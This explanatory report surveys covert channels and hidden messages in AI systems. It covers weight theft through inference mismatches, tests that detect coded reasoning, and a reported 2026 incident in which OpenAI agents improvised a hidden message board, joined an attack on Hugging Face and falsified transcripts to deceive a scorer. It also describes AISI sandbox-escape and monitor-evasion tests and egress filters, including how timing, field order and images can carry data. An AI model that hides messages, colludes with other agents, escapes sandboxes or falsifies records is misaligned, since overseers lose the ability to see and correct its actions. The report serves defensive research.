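Some ways of running a model faster would let an attacker hide more information. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, so more than one token may pass the check at many positions.

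### How long a theft would take

Rinberg and colleagues consider a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out about a terabyte of text a day. If an attacker could use all of that traffic, he could copy out the weights in about a day. If replay limits him to 0.5% of the traffic, he gets five gigabytes a day and needs 200 days. By then the company may have found him, or the model may be out of date.

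The 200-fold slowdown somewhat overstates the benefit of replay, because it assumes an attacker who uses the full 17 bits per token, and he would produce gibberish that any filter would catch. If he wanted readable text with about one bit of free choice per token, he could send at most that one bit even without replay, so a limit of 0.09 bits slows him by a factor of about 12.

The number of days also depends on how much text the service produces. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) rounds the limit to 0.1 bits per token and applies it to a cluster of 200,000 graphics processors that each write 2,000 tokens a second. An attacker who controlled every answer could steal a terabyte in under three days. The table gives the number of days for three leakage rates and three volumes of traffic. A terabyte of text is about 250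 billion tokens at four bytes each. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) cites daily traffic of 2 trillion tokens for OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models.

| Hidden bits per token | 250 billion tokens a day | 2 trillion tokens a day | 35 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 320 days | 40 days | 2.3 days |
| 0.03 | 1,070 days | 133 days | 7.7 days |
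| 0.007 | 4,570 days | 571 days | 33 days |

All of these figures assume that the attacker controls the whole service. If he controlled a tenth of it, the theft would take ten times as long. But *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers thieves who compress the weights before sending them. If they could shrink a model to a quarter of its size, 320 days would become 80.

Compression can also help the company. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that text is generally easier to compress than weights. A company could therefore compress its answers and set a stricter cap on outgoing data without cutting off its customers.

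### A false-positive rate with two values

Rinberg and colleagues give the false-positive rate for their main result as below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract, but as 10⁻²% (0.01%) in the main text. The lower figure is probably right, because the paper's graphs show the rate in percent and Cankaya and colleagues also read it as 0.01%.

The false-alarm rate is the share of clean tokens that the rule wrongly flags as dangerous, so the share of clean answers with at least one false alarm is much higher. At a rate of 0.01%, about 5% of clean 500-token answers would contain a wrongly flagged token, and at 1%, more than 99% would.

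If a company raised an alarm at every dangerous token, it would soon be investigating clean traffic. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested this policy on series of 250 answers. For Llama-3.2-3B, such a series has about 52,000 tokens, so a false alarm rate of 0.01% per token would produce about five false alarms. The policy raised an alarm in 98.4% of the clean series from that model and in every clean series from the other three models.

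They chose this policy themselves, since Rinberg and colleagues had not said how to combine the results for many tokens. But it illustrates a general problem with repeated checks, which is that even if each check has only a small chance of a false alarm, at least one false alarm becomes almost certain as the checks continue.

### Adding up evidence across answers

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues designed a test that a company can run for as long as it likes, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The test updates a running total of the evidence after each answer.

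A single mismatch is weak evidence of a hidden message, since between 41% and 87% of clean answers contained at least one. The test therefore looks for answers with a mismatch at a wide margin. It uses seven thresholds for what counts as wide, so the company does not have to guess which one will expose an attacker. The company first runs the test on known clean answers and calculates a cautious upper limit, q, on how often they exceed each threshold.

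The evidence for each threshold starts at 1. After every answer, the test multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the answer had a mismatch above the threshold and 0 if it did not. The number λ works like the size of a bet that the server is cheating. The test sets it before looking at the answer, using only earlier answers:

λ = (r − q) / (q(1 − q)).

Here r is the estimated rate so far. For the jth answer, r is the number of earlier answers that exceeded the threshold plus one half, all divided by j. If r is below q, λ is zero and the evidence stays the same. λ never exceeds 0.5/q, so a single answer cannot cut the evidence by more than half.

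Suppose q is 0.1, and three of the first nine answers exceeded the threshold. For the tenth, r is 3.5/10 = 0.35, and λ is 0.25/0.09, or about 2.78. If the tenth answer also exceeds the threshold, the test multiplies the evidence by 1 + 2.78 × 0.9 = 3.5, because such an answer is 3.5 times as likely at a rate of 35% as at the clean rate of 10%. If it does not, the factor is 1 − 2.78 × 0.1 = 0.72. Evidence of 4 would therefore rise to 14 or fall to 2.9.

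On clean traffic, this is a fair bet at best. If 10% of answers exceed the threshold, the average factor is 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.72, or about 1, so the evidence doesn't tend to grow. Jean Ville proved that the chance of multiplying your stake by 200 in a game like this is at most 1 in 200, no matter how long you play. The test averages the evidence for the seven thresholds and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 0.5%, and the researchers add another 0.5% for the possibility that one of the limits q was too low.

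The guarantee holds only while conditions stay the same. If customers start asking different kinds of questions, or the company changes its software, honest mismatches may become more common and the company may have to measure q again. The server must also have been free of the attacker's control when the company measured q, because otherwise the attacker's own mismatches would count as normal.

### Which senders the running test caught

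The researchers tested two kinds of attacker. The first did not know the seed, so he could not tell where the near ties were. The second knew the seed and replaced tokens only at near ties, where honest mismatches also occur. The researchers ran the second attack at three speeds, depending on how close a tie had to be before the attacker used it.

The table shows how many answers the test typically needed to catch the attacker without the seed, and how often it caught the attacker with the seed within 250 answers. The figures in brackets are hidden bits per token.

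| Model | Without the seed, median answers to alarm | With the seed, slow | With the seed, medium | With the seed, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 (0.10) | 0% (0.007) | 46% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 (0.18) | 6% (0.010) | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 (0.16) | 0% (0.010) | 0% (0.024) | 2% (0.046) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 (0.12) | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |

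The test caught the attacker without the seed every time and never raised an alarm on clean answers. The policy of reacting to every dangerous token missed this attacker completely, because all of the attacker's tokens were among the model's top candidates and so counted only as suspicious. It also raised false alarms on clean answers, because honest sampling occasionally picks a much less likely token, which counts as dangerous if the replay disagrees. On Llama, the policy raised an alarm on 63% of series from the slowest attacker with the seed, a lower rate than for clean traffic.

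Knowing the seed helped the attacker most on the last two models in the table, both mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. They had about three to four times as many innocent mismatches per token as the other two, including more at wide margins, so the attacker's swaps stood out less. A tiny rounding difference might send a token through different parts and change the scores much more than it otherwise would, but the researchers caution that four models are too few to show that this design caused the extra mismatches.

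The results of 0% and 100% are less certain than they look. The researchers made 1,000 series for each setting by drawing repeatedly from the same 250 answers, so the series are not independent. The test's limits were also set from only 125 clean answers, so q cannot be lower than about 5.6%, even if none of those answers exceeded the threshold. An attacker who stayed below that rate would build up no lasting evidence. With 10,000 clean answers, q could be as low as 0.07%, which might expose some of the attackers that the test missed.

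Both attacks also relied on the accomplice seeing the probabilities of the top candidates. Some companies do not provide these, and the two codes in the study would fail without them. An attacker could still use a slower code that the accomplice can read from the words alone.

### Removing the innocent mismatches

If honest servers never produced a mismatch, an attacker could not use near ties to hide a message. Cankaya found that ordinary software can often prevent such mismatches. Two graphics processors of the same type gave bit-for-bit identical results when they ran the same model with the same software, the same division of work and the same number of simultaneous requests. Only the number of requests normally changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

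The exceptions were some models with compressed weights, whose software added numbers in an order that varied unpredictably from run to run. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates several types of NVIDIA graphics processor on an ordinary computer. The program matched the real hardware on all 71 million values compared in the part of Qwen3-4B that is hardest to imitate. A company could therefore use it to check a server without owning the same hardware, though it does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models.

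Imitating the hardware is slow, but checking only a random sample of answers keeps the work manageable. If 0.1% of all answers are false, checking 3,200 a day gives a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. Cankaya estimates that this would take about three server processors for a large model, or at least ten times as many when the extra work of imitation is included.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest a simpler change for companies that cannot get identical results. When several tokens are nearly tied, the server could always choose the one that comes first in the alphabet. This would take away most of the attacker's choices and make little difference to readers, since an honest server might have written any of those tokens.

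### Small secrets and trained models

Slowing an attacker down protects a terabyte of model weights much better than it protects a short secret such as a password. Encryption keys are often only 128 or 256 bits long. At the rates estimated in the study by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, an attacker without the seed could have sent roughly 130 to 740 bits before an alarm was typically raised. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the fastest attacker with the seed could have sent about 2,000 bits in 250 answers without raising an alarm.

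Random checks are also a poor defence against a single leak. If a service sends out three million answers a day and checks 3,200 of them, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of checking the one answer in which an attacker hid a key. The company could instead hold back every answer until it passes the replay. Since replaying an answer is 3 to 10 times faster than writing it, this might require roughly 10% to 30% more computing, and customers would wait longer.

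Even then, the attacker could send a little information without changing any tokens, so every token sent would still match the replay. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a server that stops partway through an answer and falsely reports a hardware fault. The choice of where to stop in an answer of 8,000 tokens carries about 13 bits. A cluster of 200,000 graphics processors might have about 96 real faults a day, so an attacker could send more than 1,000 bits a day without an unusual number of failures.

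Replay also depends on the trusted copy being clean. If an attacker changes the weights on the server, replaying with the original weights can reveal the change. Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish a model with weights rounded to four bits from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. But if somebody trained the model to leak before the company made its copy, even a bit-exact replay will show no mismatch.

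## Measuring a hidden message by what its receiver gains

Steganalyzers and activation probes, like replay, need a clean baseline for comparison. If a model learned a code during its original training, there may be no earlier version that wrote without it.

Picking out clean samples of such a model's reasoning requires already knowing which ones hide a message. Anwar and colleagues add that another model's reasoning is a poor substitute because normal style varies so much between models and training methods. OpenAI's o3, for example, has used words strangely in its chain of thought, and it is unclear whether this was an attempt at a code or a harmless habit.

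Their alternative is to examine how much a text helps its reader. Alice hides a message because she wants Bob to act on it. If Bob makes much better escape plans after reading her letter about soup, and an equally clever prisoner who doesn't know the code gains nothing from the same letter, the warden has evidence of a hidden message even if he sees nothing odd in the wording.

### The steganographic gap

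The measurement compares how well two readers do a task with known answers, both with and without the text. One reader is the suspected receiver, and the other is a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not have the code.

Let X be the task, Y the correct answers and Z the suspicious text. U(Y | X) is the best average score a reader can achieve from the task alone, and U(Y | X, Z) is the best it can achieve with the text as well. The reader's gain is

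I = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X).

The steganographic gap is the receiver's gain minus the sentinel's:

Δ = I(receiver) − I(sentinel).

Dividing Δ by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap, which is the share of the text's usefulness that only the receiver can exploit.

Suppose the task is 100 multiple-choice questions about the guards' routine. Bob gets 50 right without the letter and 90 with it, while the sentinel goes from 50 to 60. Their gains are 40 and 10 points, so the gap is 30 points and the normalised gap is 0.75. If a weaker sentinel went from 30 to 70 instead, the gap would be zero because the letter would have helped both readers equally, even though Bob would still score 20 points higher.

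The gap can be large even if a distribution-preserving method leaves no trace in the text. It depends more on how useful the hidden information is than on how much there is. One bit that tells Bob which of two doors is unguarded could raise his success rate from 50% to 100%. A thousand bits with no bearing on the task would produce no gap, so this measure would normally miss a watermark that identifies a model's maker.

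### Nationality hidden in loan summaries

Anwar and colleagues tried the measure on artificial loan applications. A model summarised each application and then, in a separate run, decided whether to accept it using only the summary. The correct decision was always to accept English applicants and reject Welsh ones. Someone who knew only the applicants' finances would be right about 70% of the time.

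The sender hid the applicant's nationality. The sender and receiver were the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which the researchers trained on examples of one code at a time. They made the sentinel by training the original model to make loan decisions from 1,500 normal summaries. The sentinel made the correct decision for 68.2% of other normal summaries.

Every receiver was 100% accurate on the original summaries. The table also shows the receivers' accuracy after another model lightly or heavily paraphrased the summaries. The gap is the receiver's accuracy minus the sentinel's, which assumes that both would be equally accurate without a summary.

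| How the summary showed nationality | Receiver after light paraphrase | Receiver after heavy paraphrase | Sentinel on original summaries | Gap on original summaries (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 61% | 48% | 52 |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% | 66% | 34 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% | 73% | 28 |
| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% | 74% | 27 |
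| Neutral report or invented risks | 100% | 95% | 52% | 48 |
| Education and work praised or doubted | 100% | 100% | 72% | 28 |

All six gaps are positive, but they measure more than hidden information. The summaries with coded headings were long and analytical, and the sentinel, which had learned from short lists, tended to accept everyone. When the researchers had it first rewrite each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2%, which would reduce the gap from 52 points to about 35. Unfamiliar style therefore accounted for about 17 points, and it might produce a positive gap even for a model that used no code.

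Rewriting did not help when the summaries invented risks, warning about matters such as credit history that the applications had never mentioned. Only the receiver had learned how to treat these warnings. Anwar and colleagues count this as part of the true gap because the text misled the sentinel and informed the receiver.

A more serious problem is that the researchers trained the sentinel on 1,500 summaries they knew to be clean. An investigator would not have such summaries from a model that may always have used a code. The definition of the gap does not require clean examples, and some of the paper's other experiments used ordinary models as sentinels, but the loan results do not show how well the measure works without clean examples.

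A second loan experiment shows how much the choice of sentinel can matter. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to describe applicants of one nationality favourably and applicants of the other unfavourably, without naming either nationality. This time the sentinel was the original model, without that training. Both models made the right decision about 88% of the time with the summary, and there was no positive gap. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the code was public because any capable reader could pick up the tone.

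The last code in the table also used favourable and unfavourable descriptions, yet its gap was 28 points. The two experiments differed in several ways, including how much of the summary was slanted. Still, part of that gap may exist because the first sentinel had learned to judge applicants by their finances and gave little weight to tone.

### Where paraphrasing finds nothing

*Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (Roger, 2025) introduced a different test that also measures how useful a text is. Researchers collect a model's chains of thought, have another model paraphrase them, and train one copy of a base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the second copy does much worse, the original wording may have carried something useful that the paraphrase removed. On mathematics problems, the results suggested that encoded reasoning played no significant role.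 Anthropic later used the test on Claude Opus 4.6.

Anwar and colleagues tested only the part of the procedure that the rest depends on, which is whether paraphrasing removes a code. Their light paraphraser followed a version of Roger's instructions adapted for ordinary prose, and it reliably removed only the code based on active and passive voice. Their heavy paraphraser, which was instructed to destroy every possible hidden signal, disrupted all four codes in formatting and wording but left the two codes in the content almost intact. Much as Zhou and May found, paraphrasing that preserves a text's meaning also preserves any message carried by that meaning.

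If the two retrained copies do equally well, there may have been no code, or the code may have survived the paraphrase. A difference between them is ambiguous too, since mistakes in the heavy paraphrases could by themselves make the copy trained on them do worse. A language-model judge found that the heavy paraphraser had damaged the content of 16% of the summaries, compared with 3% for the light one. One paraphrase changed annual expenses to monthly expenses, and another changed 12 years in a job to "a decade and a half". On summaries with no code, the heavy paraphraser lowered the sentinel's accuracy at rejecting applicants from 67% to 59%.

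The gap can help separate these explanations. For the code that praised or doubted an applicant's education and work, the gap was 28 points on the original summaries, 29 after light paraphrasing and 30 after heavy paraphrasing, so the code survived. For the code that used the words "employment" and "job", heavy paraphrasing changed the gap from 28 points to −32, probably because the receiver still relied on those words after the paraphraser had changed them.

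The paper also argues about how the gap compares with language-model judges, but it doesn't test them against each other on the loan summaries. A judge might well have noticed headings entirely in lower case. Anwar and colleagues think statistical tests that need little computation could serve as a first screen, with the gap reserved for cases that need closer study.

### Codes in a model's own reasoning

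A model that encodes its own reasoning is both the sender and the receiver of the hidden message, so an investigator knows which receiver to test. The model first writes a chain of thought. Then the model and the sentinel each try to answer the question immediately, once with that text and once without it.

Anwar and colleagues use "steganographic reasoning" for any reasoning that a monitor cannot follow. Their three experiments mostly concern what Schulz and colleagues call encoded reasoning, since the text was not disguised as innocent. Anwar's team also planted every code themselves, because current models have little ability of this kind.

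The simplest experiment used school mathematics problems and Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Qwen2.5-14B answered 32% of the problems correctly without its chain of thought and 91% with it. A second copy of the model acted as the sentinel. With half of the words in cipher, the sentinel gained 35 percentage points and the receiver gained 59, a normalised gap of about 0.41. With every word in cipher, the sentinel gained nothing and the normalised gap was 1. The receiver always saw plain text, so the experiment tested the measure but did not search for a real code.

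When the text was not in cipher, a much smaller sentinel gained more than the receiver. Its score rose from 15% to 93%, so the gap was −19 points. Using a weak sentinel can therefore mask a code if the sentinel benefits more than the receiver from the readable part of a text.

In the second experiment, reinforcement learning taught small models to track a coin using code words. One model used "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another could also use "East" and "West". For the model with four code words, the normalised gap was 0.92 when the sentinel had learned none of them and 0.29 when it had learned two. Giving a sentinel more time to reason also narrowed the gap, as it began to work out the code.

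The researchers then trained a paraphraser, rewarding it for reducing the gap and penalising it if the receiver began to make mistakes. The paraphraser learned to turn the code words back into heads and tails. The sentinel's gain rose from about 4 points to 48 while the receiver's stayed at 51, so the normalised gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06.

In the third experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to reason in a cipher that replaced pairs of letters. It wrote programs with a backdoor triggered by a secret input, and the task was to find that input from the reasoning. The table shows how many percentage points each reader gained after GPT-4.1 trained on 5,000 or 6,000 examples.

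| Training examples | Trained GPT-4.1 (receiver) | Ordinary GPT-4.1 (sentinel) | GPT-5 (sentinel) | Normalised gap with GPT-4.1 | Normalised gap with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 87 | 78 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 6,000 | 24 | 19 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

GPT-5 often returned an empty answer, which makes it look worse at finding the secrets. Anwar and colleagues suspect that its safety training makes it avoid scrambled text. Much of its gap may therefore come from not attempting the task, since ordinary GPT-4.1 could find most of the same secrets after 5,000 examples.

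The normalised gap can also mislead on its own. With GPT-5 as the sentinel, it rose from 0.65 to the maximum of 1.00, but the receiver had become much worse at finding the secret, and the plain gap fell from 56 points to 24. An investigator needs both numbers to tell whether a code has become more useful or just harder for the sentinel to read.

### When the receiver or the task is unknown

If a model leaks company secrets to an outsider, as in TrojanStego, the company cannot test the receiver. It could have the model read its own messages instead, but a model that can write a code may be unable to read it. In the second loan experiment, the model had learned to slant its summaries by nationality, but neither it nor the sentinel could identify the nationality from them, so the measured gap was zero.

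This measure can also miss a code if it uses the wrong task. In another Rot13 experiment, the researchers put every word in cipher but left the numbers readable, and inserted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" into half of the texts. On a set of difficult exam questions, the gap was only 2.5 points when the task was to find the answer, because the numbers were enough to work it out. The gap was 37 points when the task was to say whether the text mentioned being evaluated.

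Anwar and colleagues recommend testing many tasks based on specific threats. Each added task can only reduce the range of messages that escape notice, but they proved that no finite list of tasks can catch every message. A sender who shares a key with the receiver can always hide an encrypted message that is useless for every task on the list but useful for another.

Even with the right task, a test can miss a hidden message if it leaves out something the receiver will see later. Suppose a lamp in the prison yard is on or off at random, and Alice's hidden bit tells Bob whether a lit lamp means the left door or the right. If Bob can't see the lamp, the bit doesn't help him choose a door, so the gap is zero. Once he can see it, the bit lets him choose correctly every time. For an AI agent, the missing detail could be a web page that it visits only in real use, or its belief that nobody is testing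 it.

To use this measure, investigators must also be able to show both readers the same text and safely observe their responses. They will miss a message if the receiver waits until after the test to act on it. Anwar and colleagues hope to avoid choosing a task by giving both readers many different prompts and looking for consistent differences in their answers. Differences in the readers' style or ability could cause false alarms with this approach too.

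In practice, nobody can be sure they have found the best score the sentinel or the receiver could reach. Underestimating the sentinel's score can cause a false alarm, and underestimating the receiver's can hide a real message. A gap between the two scores is stronger evidence if it persists with several capable sentinels, but it still cannot show that the sender meant to hide anything.

A receiver that recognises the test might also do badly on purpose. Ignoring the text completely could look suspicious, so it would have to lower its score to about the sentinel's level. Anwar and colleagues suggest making this harder by hiding which sentinel they use or using several at once, but none of their experiments included a receiver trained to cheat.

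## Monitoring AI agents in use in 2026

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a long task, for example by running programs, editing files or opening web pages. Its final answer may be a small part of what it writes, so a filter that checks only final answers can miss most of its communication. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents did little to disguise the messages, and anyone who looked in the right place could have read most of them.

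### A message board in a software store

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a security test in which each agent has to exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI started tens of thousands of them, each in its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), but they all fetched software packages from the same internal store, Artifactory, where they could see traces of each other's activity.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to examine OpenAI's records. They found that an agent with an impossible task started the main message board late on 8 July by creating a folder in the store and using the folder's name to ask other agents for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in the same way.

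Most of these messages were in clipped English, in capital letters with underscores for spaces. The board was a covert channel, because OpenAI had not intended the store to carry messages. One agent called it "a covert mailbox among agents" in its reasoning. It was not steganography, however, because the folder names did not look innocent. The agents even began them with "zz", probably to put the messages at the top of their usual tool's listing, which was in reverse alphabetical order.

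Files were harder to read at a glance because the agents usually compressed them, encoded them in Base64 and split them across about a million folder names. Decoding them requires no key, and METR decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files it identified. Many of the others had arrived damaged or incomplete.

On 13 July, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages after one accidentally posted under another's name. A signature proves who wrote a message but leaves the message readable. The agents could also have encrypted their messages. OpenAI's technical report on the incident mentions an archive that one agent encrypted before uploading it to a public page.

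An open channel like this can carry far more data than a hidden one. METR's example file fragments are about 180 characters long. If that length is typical, a million fragments could hold about 140 megabytes at six bits per character. Hiding that much data in prose would take more than a billion tokens at one bit per token.

### What OpenAI noticed at the time

OpenAI's staff had seen such boards before. According to OpenAI, agents first left each other notes as plain text files in the store during training in May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent use the board and reach the internet without permission.

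On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to agents that were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the store. OpenAI investigated, found that agents had taken control of the store, and replaced it with an empty one. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were posting messages again the next day.

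Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected it with its own agents on 20 July, while investigating another security alert.

These alarms responded to network activity and a crashed server, not to the content of the messages. A better detector of hidden messages would have made little difference, because people had already found the board in June and could read it. They had no rule that unplanned communication between agents should stop a test.

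OpenAI had also turned off the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the agents' full abilities. One such safeguard is auto-review, in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run. When OpenAI later tried auto-review on records of the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The test was preliminary and came after OpenAI knew what had happened. It also concerned the attack more than the messages, and a reviewer that stops an attempt to break into a server might still allow an agent to create a folder.

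Other organisations have had similar trouble. METR notes reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest security tests after agents acted against real people, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Before resuming, it restricted internet access and began to monitor the tests while they ran.

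### What investigators could read afterwards

METR's team received the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and raw chain of thought. They searched the transcripts for the action that posted each of 100 random messages. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity, though many transcripts had small gaps. Agents also used other parts of the store and some outside services, but apparently much less than the board.

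Agents wrote openly in their chains of thought that they had found each other, that the attack was outside their task and that they wanted to help their "peers". A monitor reading this text as it was generated could have noticed the board within hours.

OpenAI also searched the chains of thought from an earlier training run. Unauthorised communication stayed about equally common throughout the run, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the behaviour developed from training in which agents were supposed to work together through an official tool.

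Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR's team gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. It made mistakes, including reporting nonexistent differences between two datasets, and the team could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

METR's researchers often needed a lot of context to interpret one of the messages, while other agents seemed to understand it immediately. This may be because the agents ran the same or similar models on similar tasks. By Anwar and colleagues' measure, such shorthand could produce a steganographic gap between the agents and an outside reader, even if no agent meant it as a code.

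Some transcripts were unreliable. The agents looked for ways to falsify the record because they believed an automated scorer would check how they had solved their tasks, although OpenAI had not set up a scorer that read transcripts. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which the record showed one command but the computer had run another. All the examples it found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning was about deceiving the scorer, not people.

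OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two refer to different logs. Either way, a monitor that relies on a list of an agent's commands needs to get that list from a system the agent cannot alter.

The investigation cannot rule out that the agents hid messages. The store contained another 18.8 million entries without the "zz" prefix. METR and an OpenAI researcher examined them, partly through a random sample, and saw no sign of deliberate communication. Such a search can find recognizable messages, but it would probably miss one disguised as an ordinary request for a package.

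### Reasoning text as evidence

OpenAI now plans to monitor more of its agents' chains of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Bengio, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) recommended this kind of monitoring but warned that it misses some misbehaviour. Such monitoring would have worked well in July because the agents wrote down what they were doing, but later models may do so less reliably.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), which drew partly on 25 interviews with experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues expected the foundations of AI oversight to erode unless somebody intervened. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues followed this up with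 AISI's own tests of new models. They reported that many of the properties monitors depend on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, describes a test of how much mathematics a model can do without writing down any steps for a monitor to read. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take the student about six minutes.

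In another test, researchers told models to leave certain things out of their chains of thought. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. An agent with this ability could post a message without mentioning it in its reasoning. The test shows only what models can do when instructed, and AISI has no figures on how often they do it in normal use.

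In a third test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their commands but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, code-named DERWENT, did so in 32%.

The 45% counts only runs in which Mythos 5.2 tried to escape. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs. The monitor also caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated steps, but this is less reassuring for covert messages, because leaving a note for another agent may take just one ordinary-looking command.

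AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored, so a monitor's success rate in a test may not hold in normal use. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI thinks monitoring is still useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### Outlets other than text

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and commands can still miss information hidden in an image or in the timing of the agent's messages. In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, Metere (2026) considers an agent under an attacker's influence, perhaps through instructions planted in a web page. The attacker wants the agent to send a secret to somebody who can see its outgoing messages.

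When an agent calls a tool, it often sends a list of labelled fields, such as a name, a date and an amount. The tool usually ignores their order, so the agent can hide information in it. Ten fields can appear in 3,628,800 orders, enough to encode almost 22 bits. A filter can remove this information by sorting the fields alphabetically, without affecting tools that ignore the order.

Timing is more disruptive to control. If an observer can distinguish 60 possible moments for sending a message, the choice of moment can carry up to 5.9 bits. Adding a random delay makes this signal less reliable. Releasing messages on a fixed schedule removes it, but also delays urgent messages. The size and number of messages can also carry information.

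Images and sound can hide more data than text, because people do not notice small changes in colour or very high tones. Metere's filter rounds colours to coarser steps, which destroys information hidden in the smallest differences. An agent could still encode data by varying the overall brightness from one image to the next, and removing all such variation would ruin the images. It can also encode data as audible tones, which no classifier can reliably tell from genuine recordings.

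For this reason, the filter lets a picture or recording through unaltered only if a trusted program, such as one that draws charts, has signed it cryptographically. It degrades all others without judging whether they look suspicious. This protects against an agent that makes its own images, but not against an attacker who has taken over the trusted program.

### Limits on destination, content and capacity

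Companies commonly restrict which computers an agent may contact. OpenAI did this in July, and its agents had no direct access to the internet. But they were allowed to contact the software store, so using the message board did not break the restriction.

A company can also scan an agent's outgoing messages for passwords, customer records or other recognisable secrets, and block any that contain them. Such a scanner might have stopped agents from posting stolen passwords on the board, but it would miss a request for help with an impossible task, because the request contains no such secrets.

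Metere therefore adds a limit on how much hidden information may pass, even when the destination is allowed and the content looks harmless. His monitor gives each destination an allowance that refills at a steady rate. Each suspicious message uses up some of the allowance, and if it runs out, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages.

Suppose the account can hold 500 bits and refills by 50 bits an hour. A message with 60 characters of Base64 can carry up to 360 bits, so it passes and leaves 140 bits. A second message of the same size must then wait about four and a half hours. In the long run, the agent can send an average of at most 1,200 such bits a day.

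A limit on how much hidden information an agent can send works only if the monitor can estimate how much a message might hide. Base64 is easy to recognise, but a distribution-preserving method produces text that looks like ordinary text. To be safe, the monitor would have to assume that every sentence hides as much information as its choice of wording allows, and it would soon block honest messages.

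Metere's monitor uses another model to rephrase the text. A code carried by the text's meaning may survive rephrasing, as in earlier experiments. If the rephrasing model is unavailable, the monitor sends the original text unchanged, so an attacker would benefit from making that model fail.

Metere tested the design with 15 ways of hiding information. He measured what remained as the mutual information between the bits sent and the bits recovered. For random bits that the receiver gets wrong with probability e, whichever value was sent, this is

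1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

If 10% of the bits are wrong, about 0.53 bits of information get through for each bit sent, and nothing gets through if half are wrong. Metere reports that no information gets through any channel the filter could destroy, and that a small fixed amount at most gets through in image brightness. These results apply to the 15 methods and receivers he tested, and somebody who designed a new method around the filter might get more information through.

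He also acknowledges that an agent can always signal one bit by choosing whether to send a message. At one bit per hour, it could send a 256-bit encryption key in 11 days.

In the July incident, agents posted about 63,000 short messages and 970,000 file fragments to the board between 7 and 13 July, an average of 53 messages and 810 fragments per agent. A limit of 100 folder names per agent would have stopped most of the file sharing. But the average agent could still have posted all of its short messages, any one of which could hold a stolen password.
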